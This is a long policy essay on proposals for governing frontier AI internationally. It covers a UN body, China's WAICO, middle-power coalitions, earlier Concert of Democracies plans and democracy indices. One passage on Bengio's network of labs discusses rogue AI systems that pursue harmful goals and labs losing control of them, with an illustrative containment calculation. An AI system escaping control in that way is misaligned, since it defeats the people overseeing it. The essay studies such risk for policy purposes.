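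4. A body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The UN would work on this with regional organisations and independent assessors.

The fourth step requires the biggest concession from Washington, because an American company might need an international body's approval to release a model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing even by his own government.

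Ryan's main precedents are the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, which included rivals as well as friends. The treaty exempts five nuclear states from its ban on nuclear weapons, so it is better evidence that enemies can share an institution than that all members need an equal say.

Ryan also discusses how a decade of negotiations on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that because verification is hard, work on it should start early. The episode also shows that one powerful state, even a democracy, can wreck a broad agreement.

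### What the UN has built

The UN now has two bodies for AI, neither of which can inspect a lab or stop a release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year remit. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July 2026. They made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

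The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and campaigners in Geneva that month. It has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The ten months between the two meetings are longer than most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models.

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. A universal body might therefore spend more of its time on access to AI than on restraint, because most of its members want access. O'Keefe's exchange of benefits for restraint is one way to link access with restraint.

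The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes something similar within the UN. The dialogue would lead to a single framework agreement that combines common methods for evaluating frontier models with wider access to the technology. Governments would negotiate annexes to the agreement and could settle the easier parts first, but they would still have to agree on who may enter an American or Chinese lab.

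The United States sent only working-level officials to Geneva. Participants at a meeting of AI policy specialists later in July doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues. One participant thought the UN could at best coordinate the work of other institutions.

### China's organisation

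China has moved faster. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. By November 2026 WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported, and China had become the first to ratify. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk. But China's foreign ministry said it was still working to get the organisation fully running.

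WAICO's founders include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. India stayed out, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026), and no member of the G7 or the EU was among the first signatories. Specialists at the July meeting called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" and said few African states had joined. The second claim looks wrong, since ten of the 29 countries on a list published by the Russian outlet 360 are African, and Togo, Sudan and Tanzania signed two weeks later.

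The formal rules do not give China control. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that a council of all the members makes the decisions and can meet only if two-thirds of the members are present. It seeks consensus first, and if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 could meet and 18 of those could pass a measure without China. In practice, China has more influence than the other members because it is the host and the only member with models near the frontier.

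WAICO does more to help its members develop AI than to restrain them. China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and new AI centres with regional groups such as the African Union, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Members also aim for common approaches to safety, but the Kazakh legal news site Zakon reports that the agreement covers only civilian AI, so it would not cover the drone armies and other military systems that Amodei fears.

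The organisation could still matter without binding rules. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's bid to lead on governance depends on the popularity of its open-weight models. A government that trains its engineers on those models may well adopt Chinese technical standards. In Shanghai, President Xi also warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint likely to appeal to countries affected by American export controls.

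In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Kazakhstan had signed up to both Pax Silica and WAICO. A strict version of this policy would leave two groups, each without the other's most important members, and neither could do the inspections Ryan wants.

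### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) had earlier proposed a coalition of democracies with a different purpose from Amodei's. It would be a network of non-profit labs in several democracies, funded mainly by governments but independent of them. Their only mission would be to build safe AI that could defend humanity against rogue AI, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. The labs' rules would forbid using AI to seek military or economic dominance.

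He wanted several countries involved because any one of them could fail. If the only democracy with advanced AI lost its democratic institutions, nobody could resist whoever took over. If a lab lost control of a system, the other labs could fight it with systems at least as capable. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the labs and work with a global body, such as the UN, on safety standards for every country.

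More labs also mean more chances for an accident. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each lab independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing a rogue AI, and that nobody could stop a rogue AI produced by a lab working alone. The risk of disaster with one lab is then 5 per cent. With five labs, the chance that at least one produces a rogue AI is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. The network is safer than the single lab only if it can contain a rogue AI more than about 78 per cent of the time.

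The labs' failures might not be independent either. Bengio wants the labs to share discoveries so that none gets far ahead, but this could also spread a faulty safety method. If all five relied on it, the systems meant to contain a rogue AI might fail in the same way. He hopes the labs will pursue different approaches, which would reduce this danger.

Secrecy is another difficulty. Bengio would keep the defensive methods and any advances in capability confidential so that criminals or a rogue AI could not exploit them. He would share safety methods and harmless applications more widely. To China, though, a secret network of democratic labs working with their countries' security agencies could look like an attempt to win a decisive lead. The ban on seeking dominance would reassure China only if it could check that the labs were obeying the ban.

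Bengio has since taken on his role at the UN. The panel makes no recommendations, so it is hard to tell from its report whether he would still limit the network to democracies.

### What middle powers could do together

Interest in a coalition of middle powers grew in 2026 as allies lost confidence in Washington. *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* (Emerson, 2026) builds on a speech at Davos that January, in which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged democratic middle powers to work together. In June the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Allied countries learned that they could lose access to American AI through no fault of their own.

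Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) sets such a coalition the modest goal of having enough capacity and choice that it doesn't have to obey either superpower. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share expensive resources such as computing clusters and large training runs. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other areas where control matters more than price. They would keep buying from American companies and use Chinese open models where safe.

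Others want the coalition to build frontier AI itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Leicht's *The Moonshot* describes what a joint frontier project would require, and says readers can take the description either as a plan or as proof that the idea would never work.

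The most ambitious proposal is to stop the development of superintelligence. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* argues that a middle power allied to a superpower would have little influence over whether its ally kept control of the technology. Even if the ally did, the middle power would have to hope that the ally respected its sovereignty. Most middle powers would therefore do better to deter everyone, including the United States, from building superintelligence.

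### Their leverage and its limits

Middle powers hold several choke points in the chip supply chain, including Dutch lithography machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. They are also large customers. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, and Brookings suggests that governments commit part of such budgets to one another's AI suppliers. A well-funded public project might also keep researchers who would otherwise leave for Silicon Valley.

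Withholding some of these assets would have an effect sooner than withholding others. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, chipmakers could keep using the ones they had for a while. A halt to South Korean memory exports would hurt faster, because every new AI chip needs memory. But South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for military protection, and their companies would lose their best customers in a boycott. Brookings advises against using the choke points as threats at all. That advice suits its modest goal, but a coalition that wanted to stop an American superintelligence project would need to make threats that Washington found credible.

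The coalition has far less compute than the United States. The UN panel reports that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for everyone else. Much of that remainder runs on American chips. Noetra, a Japanese consortium building AI for robots, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so the US government could hamper one of the coalition's best projects by refusing an export licence.

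A coalition of middle powers would also be short of money. The EU hopes to raise about €30 billion (some $35 billion), including private investment, for up to seven large AI data centres. Five American technology companies together expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, about 20 times as much. The coalition would also have few leading developers. South Korea produced eight of the notable AI models of 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

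Advocates of a coalition often respond to such figures by citing Airbus. Taylor and Tan (2025), in *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, recall how European governments created it to compete with Boeing. Brookings compares it with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that never produced a serious rival to the American providers. Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers with binding orders, whereas Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital, and no product that any one party was responsible for. Even a frontier AI project structured like Airbus would face competitors who release better models every few months, a much faster pace than in aircraft.

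### Speed, leverage and consent

The entente could start soonest, because its members already control the chips and have export laws to build on. The first of the EU's new data centres will not open until about mid-2028, and Noetra's model for robots is due around 2030. A middle-power project or a UN inspectorate would probably come too late if powerful AI arrives within the few years Amodei expects, but both would have time to develop if it takes until the late 2030s.

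A universal institution would also have only as much leverage as its strongest members gave it. The UN could build wider support for an agreement between the United States and China and help monitor it, but it could not force either country to sign. Its advantage is that the countries bound by its rules would have agreed to them. The entente would ask outsiders to accept limits written by a few rich countries, and a country like Kenya might see Brookings' coalition of Europe, Japan and South Korea in much the same way.

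Middle powers may have their greatest influence over the entente itself. At the G7 summit in June 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026). Allies could offer Washington help with export controls in return for guaranteed access to American models and places for their inspectors in American labs, much as the Europeans bargained for a later renegotiation of Intelsat. Countries that control no choke point, such as Kenya and Laos, could not make such a bargain and would still need the broader body Ryan wants.

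## League and Concert of Democracies proposals before AI

Since 2000, American officials and scholars have proposed several bodies to organise the world's democracies, as Amodei's coalition would. Two of them, the Community of Democracies and the Summits for Democracy, met regularly, but neither gained any power over its members. The history of these proposals is evidence about whether a coalition of democracies can form and act, although the earlier bodies had nothing as scarce as advanced AI to offer.

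### The Community of Democracies

After the Cold War, the Clinton administration hoped that the number of market democracies would keep growing. The Council on Foreign Relations lists the Community of Democracies among the administration's efforts to speed that growth. More than 100 governments met in Warsaw in June 2000 to found it. All but France signed a declaration of democratic principles. The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, was sceptical of Western efforts to spread democracy from outside.

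The Community of Democracies held meetings of ministers and had a caucus at the UN, but it could not make its members do anything. In 2005 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked it to support his plans for reforming the UN. Its members promised only to "actively engage in the discussion".

Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay, who had both worked on Clinton's National Security Council staff, blamed the Community of Democracies' shortcomings on its choice of members. *Democracies of the World, Unite* (2007), their article in The American Interest, points out that the first invitations went to countries such as Egypt, Qatar and Azerbaijan. David Yang, a former State Department official, blamed the Community's leadership instead, noting in a set of replies to the article (Haig, Primakov and colleagues, 2007) that a few founding members had picked the 16 governments that ran it and that the other members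 never elected them.

Neither explanation is enough. The most disputed UN reform in 2005 was enlarging the Security Council. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan wanted permanent seats, while Italy, Canada, Mexico and South Korea campaigned against creating any. All eight held competitive elections, so they would still have disagreed if the Community had stricter criteria for inviting countries or an elected committee.

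### Stronger bodies proposed after the Iraq war

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation. Some American scholars then looked for a body that could act when the Council was deadlocked but would also get the United States working with its allies again.

*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), by the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, gave a coalition of democracies a limited role. Ikenberry and Slaughter's *Forging a World of Liberty Under Law* (2006) proposed a permanent "Concert of Democracies". The report came out of a Princeton project on national security and, as Opinio Juris' *Proposal du Jour* (2007) notes, included a draft charter. Daalder and Lindsay used the same name for their own version. Senator John McCain, soon to be the Republican presidential nominee, called his a "League of Democracies" in his May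 2007 *Address at the Hoover Institution on U.S. Foreign Policy*.

| Proposal | Members | Powers | Relation to the UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Keohane | A coalition of democratic states | Authorise preventive force, subject to a later review | A second resort when the Security Council is blocked |
| Ikenberry and Slaughter | Liberal democracies that accept the Concert's obligations | Authorise collective action, including force, by a supermajority | Press for UN reform, and offer an alternative if it fails |
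| Daalder and Lindsay | About 60 established democracies | Coordinate armed forces and intelligence, cut tariffs between members, promote democracy | Start as a voting bloc inside the UN |
| McCain | Potentially more than 100 electoral democracies | Impose sanctions, open markets to members, relieve humanitarian crises | Complement the UN, and act where it fails |

Ikenberry and Slaughter wanted countries to select themselves for membership. Any state could join if it held free multiparty elections, guaranteed rights that independent courts could enforce, renounced force against other members and accepted a duty to protect people from mass atrocities. Daalder and Lindsay were stricter and would have admitted only democracies so secure that a return to autocracy was practically unthinkable. They also wanted a permanent secretariat and a budget. They calculated that the 20 largest democracies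 accounted for three-quarters of the world's defence spending, so a body that could coordinate them would have enormous resources.

The proposals also differed over China and Russia. McCain wanted his League to pressure governments such as Burma's without waiting for China or Russia to agree, and CBS News' *John McCain's Democratic Realism* notes that he wanted to keep Russia out of the G8, the club of leading industrial countries. Ikenberry and Slaughter (2008), in *Democracies must work in concert*, rejected this approach. They wanted to enlarge the G8 to 13 or 16 members, and argued that a Concert of both southern and northern democracies would insist on including China.

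### Authorising force without the Security Council

The most controversial power was the authority to approve a war. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, and in 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without a resolution authorizing it. Daalder treated Kosovo as a model. Progressive Britain (2008) quotes him arguing that when a country like Russia or China blocks the Council, responsibility must pass to the democracies.

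Tod Lindberg, an adviser to McCain, defended the idea by arguing that a decision to use force gets its legitimacy from the elected governments that support it. He thought China's agreement might be useful but would not make the decision more legitimate.

James Traub, a journalist who had written a book on the UN, replied that the Concert would have only one member in the Middle East, Israel, and would intervene almost entirely in nonmember countries. Lindberg's argument has a serious gap here, because an elected government can claim to speak for its own voters, but the people of Sudan have not voted for the governments that would send troops there. Yevgeny Primakov, a former Russian prime minister, added that the Concert would exclude nearly every country with a Muslim population.

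Buchanan and Keohane tried to make the intervening states answerable for their decisions. A government that wanted to start a preventive war would have to make its case in advance to the Security Council, and could turn to the democratic coalition if the Council was blocked. It would also have to agree to an impartial review afterwards, and would face penalties if the review found the war unjustified. Under these rules, the United States would have had to answer for its claims about Iraq's weapons once inspectors failed to find any.

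The review would work only if the strongest states submitted to it, and nobody could easily force them to pay. *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) also disputes the argument that preventive war can be justified. Buchanan and Keohane later suggested, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, that a vulnerable state could agree in advance to let others intervene under conditions it had chosen. This partly answers Traub, since the country would have consented, but it would not help with a hostile government that refused to sign.

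An AI coalition could avoid most of this dispute at first, because a country does not need a UN resolution to stop selling its own chips. But the coalition would face the problem of authorisation if it wanted to sabotage or bomb a foreign data centre.

### Whether democracies would act together

Thomas Carothers, an expert on democracy promotion, led the opposition to these proposals. His paper *Is a League of Democracies a Good Idea?* (2008) argues that they falsely assume democracies share enough interests to work together on a wide range of problems. The obvious counterexample was the split over Iraq between the United States and several of its closest allies.

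Shared values did not guarantee much action either. Alexander Haig, once NATO's supreme commander in Europe, recalled that the whole alliance agreed on keeping the Taliban out of power in Afghanistan, yet its leaders could barely raise another 2,000 to 3,000 troops. In his experience, alliances worked when the members that could make a decisive difference agreed first and then persuaded the rest to share the burden. He thought a body of 60 democracies would be bigger but no more effective.

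Lindsay replied in *The Case for a Concert of Democracies* (2009) that the same complaint applies to any large organisation, including the UN. Democracies also have disagreements, but he thought they were better at overcoming them because their shared commitment to the rule of law lets them trust one another. His main examples were NATO, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and America's security ties with Australia, Japan and South Korea.

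NATO is weaker evidence than he suggests. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found the alliance in 1949, and Greece and Turkey remained members under military rule. The Soviet threat gave all of them a reason to cooperate, whatever their form of government. Another critic, Christoph Bertram, thought Western cooperation owed much to a common history and close personal ties. Daalder and Lindsay answered that Europe went to war in 1914 and 1939 despite having plenty of such ties. They argued that Europeans had deliberately built a shared identity after 1945, and that democracies elsewhere could do the same. That may be true, but by Lindsay's own account Europe needed four decades to get from shared coal and steel production to a common currency, and Amodei expects powerful AI within a few years.

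### Whether a league would alienate the countries it left out

Carothers also thought a league would make the most important problems harder to solve. At a May 2008 debate summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2008), he listed nuclear proliferation, energy, Iraq, Middle East peace and climate change. He said all of them required help from autocracies, which a league would antagonise. He recommended separate partnerships for different problems. The United States later took a similar approach with Pax Silica, choosing partners by what they could supply.

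Charles Kupchan, who had worked for Clinton's National Security Council, made a similar case in *Minor League, Major Problems* (2008). He expected a league's costs to outweigh its benefits, and wanted the United States and its allies to invest in wider partnerships with China, Russia and the Gulf states. He also warned that a league "would expose the limits of the West's power and legitimacy" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). If its members met and could not agree, or if others ignored their decisions, everyone would see how little influence the democracies had.

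In a brief for the Stanley Center, Stephen Stedman disputed the claim that autocracies were making existing institutions fail. Democracies and autocracies cooperated well in some areas, and in others democracies were the obstacle. He thought the United States had often been at odds even with its close allies.

Supporters of the league replied that democracies could form one and still work with autocracies. They expected China to cooperate on climate change or finance when this suited its interests, whether or not democracies had formed a club. Eleven days after McCain lost the November 2008 election, the leaders of the G20, including China and Saudi Arabia, met in Washington to respond to the financial crisis. The meeting supported Kupchan's argument that democracies needed to cooperate with autocracies. It also supported the league's supporters, because China and Saudi Arabia took part even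 though NATO and the G8 already excluded them.

The reply is less convincing when the club's purpose is to weaken the countries outside it. Lindsay, one of the idea's most committed supporters, accepted this. He wrote that using the Concert to contain China or Russia would be the surest way to kill it, because other democracies would not follow Washington's lead. His prediction counts against Amodei's proposal, in which the coalition is supposed to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes, though it may no longer hold everywhere because views of China have hardened in many democracies since 2009.

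### Whether a league would restrain the United States

Ikenberry and Slaughter expected a Concert to make rash American action less likely. They argued that if Washington had proposed invading Iraq there, American voters would have taken the opposition of friendly democracies more seriously than they took the Security Council's. According to Inter Press Service, Lindberg suggested that a league might have made the war avoidable by tightening sanctions on Iraq enough to satisfy the Bush administration.

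Carothers liked the idea of a league that would restrain the United States but doubted that McCain would accept the restraint. Lindberg's own argument supports this doubt, since he did not expect the United States to give up a position it thought right just because a Concert had outvoted it. If he was right, the other members could embarrass the United States but could not stop it from acting.

According to the political scientist James Fearon's *An International Organization for Democracies?* (2013), Carothers also expected the United States to manipulate the entry rules to keep out democracies it disliked. Many people abroad saw the Security Council's refusal to approve the Iraq war as one of its finest moments, so a body meant to get round such refusals would not appeal to them.

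### How other democracies received the idea

The historian Robert Kagan (2008), who supported a league, assured critics that it could form only if the world's great democracies wanted it, because the United States could not impose it. Those democracies did not want it enough to create it. In another article for the Carnegie Endowment (2008), Carothers treated the idea as an example of Washington's insular thinking.

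Daalder and Lindsay had hoped that Brazil, Germany, India and Japan would take the lead, since all four wanted but lacked a permanent seat on the Security Council. Ikenberry and Slaughter likewise thought that rising democracies would value a Concert because it gave them more say in world affairs. But these countries did not necessarily want to use that say as Washington would. Ash Jain, a former State Department official, found India, Brazil and South Africa ambivalent about Western efforts to spread democracy and protect civilians abroad. He attributed this to their traditions of non-alignment and concern for national sovereignty. Traub thought colonialism had left India with a view of sovereignty nearly as absolute as that of the autocracies.

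In March 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. South Africa voted in favour, but Brazil, Germany and India abstained, along with Russia and China. Three of the four countries that Daalder and Lindsay had chosen to lead their Concert therefore declined to support the sort of mission it was meant to carry out. A Concert that needed the support of a large majority of its members might have found it harder to authorise the mission.

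### Smaller groups for technology

Later proposals involved fewer members and narrower tasks. American and Canadian officials discussed a group of ten leading democracies, the D-10, in 2008. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has run a regular forum for it since 2015. The council's *From the G7 to a D10* (2021) suggests that such a group develop common standards for advanced technologies and make supply chains more resilient.

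In 2020 Boris Johnson's government in Britain took up the idea of a D-10, a group of ten democracies, as a way to find alternatives to Huawei's equipment for 5G mobile networks. It wanted to bring Australia, India and South Korea together with the G7. All three attended the 2021 G7 summit in Cornwall as guests, along with South Africa, but the G7 did not become a D-10.

Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine proposed a similar group in "Uniting the Techno-Democracies" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020). Their "T-12" would consist of the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Finland, Sweden, India and Israel. They chose countries for their technological strength as well as their political systems. Finland and Sweden, for example, are home to Nokia and Ericsson, Huawei's main competitors in network equipment. The members would share information and coordinate policy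 on issues such as supply chains and technical standards.

The T-12 left out the Netherlands and Taiwan, although a plan to control advanced chips would need both. The right membership depends heavily on the task. To restrict China's access to chip-making equipment, the United States negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan and reached an understanding in January 2023. That was much closer to Haig's method than to a league, and it achieved more than the larger meetings of democracies held at about the same time.

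### The Summits for Democracy

President Biden revived the idea of a worldwide gathering with the first Summit for Democracy, held online on 9 and 10 December 2021, and invited the leaders of more than 100 countries. The Atlantic Council's *An Alliance of Democracies* (2021) describes the summit as an attempt at "democratic renewal". The United States and four other governments co-hosted the second summit in March 2023, and South Korea hosted the third in Seoul in March 2024.

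The guest list caused disputes before the first summit opened. The United States invited Pakistan, Iraq, Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo but not Hungary, Turkey, Bangladesh or Singapore. Critics suspected that strategic interests had influenced the choices, as Carothers had predicted. Pakistan declined to attend, and Hungary prevented the EU from submitting a common position. China responded with an official paper claiming that its own system was a working democracy.

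Governments at the summits wrote their own pledges and faced no penalty for breaking them. They could therefore promise things they already planned to do, which makes it hard to tell whether the summits changed anyone's behaviour. The second summit ended with a joint declaration that condemned Russia's war in Ukraine, and Brazil declined to sign it.

### What a scarce good would change

Under the earlier proposals, countries would have accepted obligations in return for status, influence or easier trade. McCain offered members "unimpeded market access", and Lindsay wanted the Concert to become a privileged trading group that would tempt autocracies to reform. His model was the EU, which eastern European countries had made painful changes to join. But members of a new league would have had to create the trade benefit themselves, by persuading their parliaments to cut tariffs against the wishes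 of protected industries. Many of them could already trade with one another on fairly good terms.

An AI coalition would start with something that many countries want and few can make. It could also begin with the handful of governments that control the chip supply chain, without first getting 60 countries to agree. Because these advantages are large, the failure of the earlier leagues is a poor guide to whether an AI coalition could attract members.

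That failure is a better guide to how members would behave after joining. A country that joins to get chips has not agreed to contain China. India might sign the coalition's security rules and still refuse to help isolate its neighbours or criticise other governments over surveillance. The coalition could threaten to cut off India's chip supply, but if it did so over every disagreement, members would start looking for other suppliers.

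Frontier AI belongs mostly to American companies under American law, so most members of a coalition of democracies would depend on the United States for their models. This makes it harder to realise Ikenberry and Slaughter's hope that fellow democracies would restrain Washington.

Disputes over membership would also become more serious. Singapore and Turkey suffered some embarrassment when they were not invited to the 2021 Summit for Democracy. A country left out of an AI coalition could lose access to advanced chips, so its government would have a much stronger reason to contest the definition of a democracy.

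## Which states count as democracies

Amodei would start his coalition with "ideologically aligned democracies" and later admit other countries that met its standards. Someone would have to define democracy, set a threshold for membership, and judge which countries meet it. The coalition would also need a rule for members that become less democratic, because a government can win a fair election, join, and then take control of its country's courts. Amodei lists some safeguards that every member must have, but he names no threshold, judge, or procedure for removing a member.

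Political scientists usually use two standards. An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections and the freedoms those elections need, such as free speech and the right to form parties. A liberal democracy also has courts, a legislature and civil liberties that constrain the government between elections. The difference matters for AI because a government that has won a fair election could still build a mass surveillance system or a drone army controlled by a few people.

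### How three indices measure democracy

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, produces the most detailed data. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses this data to sort 179 countries and territories into the four classes of the Regimes of the World scheme. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for its top leaders. An electoral autocracy holds such elections, but the elections are too unfair, or speech and association too limited, for it to count as a democracy. The other two classes are electoral democracies and liberal democracies.

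More than 4,200 experts have supplied the underlying judgements by answering questions such as how likely a legislature is to investigate a government that breaks the law, usually on a scale from 0 to 4. Some experts are stricter than others, so V-Dem uses a model related to the exam model CAISI uses to compare AI systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true independence of a country's courts is 1.2. An expert who gives a 3 to anything above 1.0 will answer 3, while a stricter one who requires 1.5 will answer 2. The model estimates how strict each expert is, partly from cases that several of them have rated, and finds the true value that best explains all the answers. It also calculates a margin of uncertainty.

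The classes depend on cut-offs. An electoral democracy needs more than 0.5 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, and adequate scores for free and multiparty elections. A liberal democracy must also score above 0.8 on a "liberal component", which averages legislative checks, judicial checks and civil liberties, and do well on access to justice and predictable laws. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-offs arbitrary, since countries on either side of one may be very similar. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies but accept that the true number could be from 74 to 95.

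Freedom House, a Washington organisation that long relied on American government grants, rates freedom more broadly. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) awards up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, with at most 4 points per question. The two totals determine whether a country is rated Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Outside analysts research each country and expert advisers check their conclusions. The analysts, advisers and Freedom House staff then agree on the final scores by consensus.

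The *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) covers 167 countries and territories and is published by the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), which sells political and economic forecasts to businesses. It averages five scores out of 10, for elections and pluralism, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. A full democracy scores above 8, a flawed democracy between 6 and 8, a hybrid regime between 4 and 6, and an authoritarian regime below 4, according to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*. Because the index is an average, a country can make up for weak civil liberties with high turnout or a well-run government. V-Dem's scheme allows less of this, since a country that fails the minimum for free elections cannot count as a democracy however well it does elsewhere.

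### Eight countries under three measures

The three organisations arrive at similar totals, but they do not always count the same countries. V-Dem counts 87 democracies, Freedom House rates 88 countries as Free, and Democracy Without Borders reports that EIU counts 80 full and flawed democracies.

| Country | Regimes of the World | Democracy Index | Freedom in the World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Liberal democracy | Full democracy | Free |
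| South Korea | Liberal democracy | Flawed democracy | Free |
| United States | Electoral democracy | Flawed democracy | Free |
| Israel | Electoral democracy | Flawed democracy | Free |
| India | Electoral autocracy | Flawed democracy | Partly Free |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | Flawed democracy | Partly Free |
| Singapore | Electoral autocracy | Flawed democracy | Partly Free |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | Authoritarian regime | Not Free |

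The table uses the 2026 editions, which cover 2025, except for six Freedom House ratings (all but those of the United States and South Korea), which come from its 2025 edition. The ratings do not reflect Hungary's April 2026 election.

A coalition could draw its line at any of several points:

| Entry rule | Which of the eight could join |
|---|---|
| Full democracy (Democracy Index) | Taiwan |
| Liberal democracy (Regimes of the World) | Taiwan, South Korea |
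| Electoral democracy or better (Regimes of the World) | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, Israel |
| Free (Freedom in the World) | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, Israel |
| Flawed democracy or better (Democracy Index) | All except the United Arab Emirates |
| Partly Free or better (Freedom in the World) | All except the United Arab Emirates |

Only Taiwan passes every test, yet Forethought would delay its membership to avoid deterring China. The hardest cases are India, Hungary and Singapore, which hold multiparty elections that V-Dem does not consider democratic. India matters most because of its size. By V-Dem's count, 26 per cent of the world's people live in democracies, and classing India as a democracy would raise this to about 44 per cent. The EIU rates India a flawed democracy, with a score of 6.96 out of 10, almost a point above the cut-off. That score fell by 0.33 in 2025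 because of electoral violence and uneven law enforcement.

A strict rule would exclude some of the countries the coalition most needs. If only V-Dem's liberal democracies could join, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and Germany would qualify, but the United States and Britain would not. The coalition would have TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and South Korea's memory makers, but it would lose Nvidia and nearly every frontier model. Canada would not qualify either, so three of the nine founders in Forethought's plan would fail this test. All three are close enough to the line that they might belong above it, given V-Dem's margins of uncertainty.

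If the coalition admitted only states that the EIU rates as full democracies, Britain would qualify but South Korea and the United States would not. The three companies that make nearly all high-bandwidth memory are based in those two countries, so the coalition could make advanced processors but would have to buy the memory from non-members.

Singapore and Malaysia, where companies package and test many of the world's chips, are harder to classify. V-Dem classes Malaysia as an electoral democracy, but barely, and Singapore as an electoral autocracy. EIU calls both flawed democracies and ranks Malaysia 42nd and Singapore 68th, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking* (2026).

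### The United States in the 2026 editions

All three organisations lowered their scores for the United States after the first year of Trump's second term. V-Dem's score fell furthest, dropping from 0.75 to 0.57 on its Liberal Democracy Index in a year and moving the country from 20th to 51st place. Nord and colleagues find only six larger one-year falls anywhere since 2000, and all six involved coups, including one by a sitting president.

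The index equals 0.25E + 0.25C + 0.5EC, where E is the electoral score raised to the power 1.585 and C is the liberal component. Because of the last term, a country gets full credit for its elections only if its government also faces checks between them. In 2025 the American electoral score was 0.74, which makes E about 0.62. Legislative checks scored 0.61, judicial checks 0.84 and civil liberties 0.82, so C was about 0.76. The formula then gives about 0.58, close to V-Dem's published figure. The liberal component was also below the 0.8 required of a liberal democracy, and the United States lost its place in that category for the first time in more than 50 years.

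Legislative checks fell the most, from 0.86 the year before. The experts thought Congress had become unlikely to question or investigate illegal acts by the executive. Judicial checks fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Freedom of expression, which is part of the electoral score, fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73, as Trump sued newspapers and threatened broadcasters' licences. The scores for elections themselves did not change because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years, so the 2025 figures rely on the 2024 vote. The midterms of November 2026 will not count until the next edition.

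EIU's score for the United States fell only from 7.85 to 7.65, so the country remained a flawed democracy, as it has been since 2016. Its score for the functioning of government fell from 6.43 to 5.71, and its score for civil liberties fell from 8.53 in EIU's *Democracy Index 2024* (2025) to 8.24. EIU asks 14 questions about the functioning of government and 17 about civil liberties, so the country lost one point in the first category and half a point in the second, out of a possible 60 across the whole index. EIU thinks the courts limited the damage.

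Freedom House cut the United States' score from 84 to 81. This is the country's lowest score since the 100-point scale began in 2002, according to eNCA's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index*. The United States kept full marks for its presidential and congressional elections, but got 2 points out of 4 on whether elected leaders determine policy. Freedom House cited a Congress that could barely pass a budget and a president who withheld money that Congress had approved.

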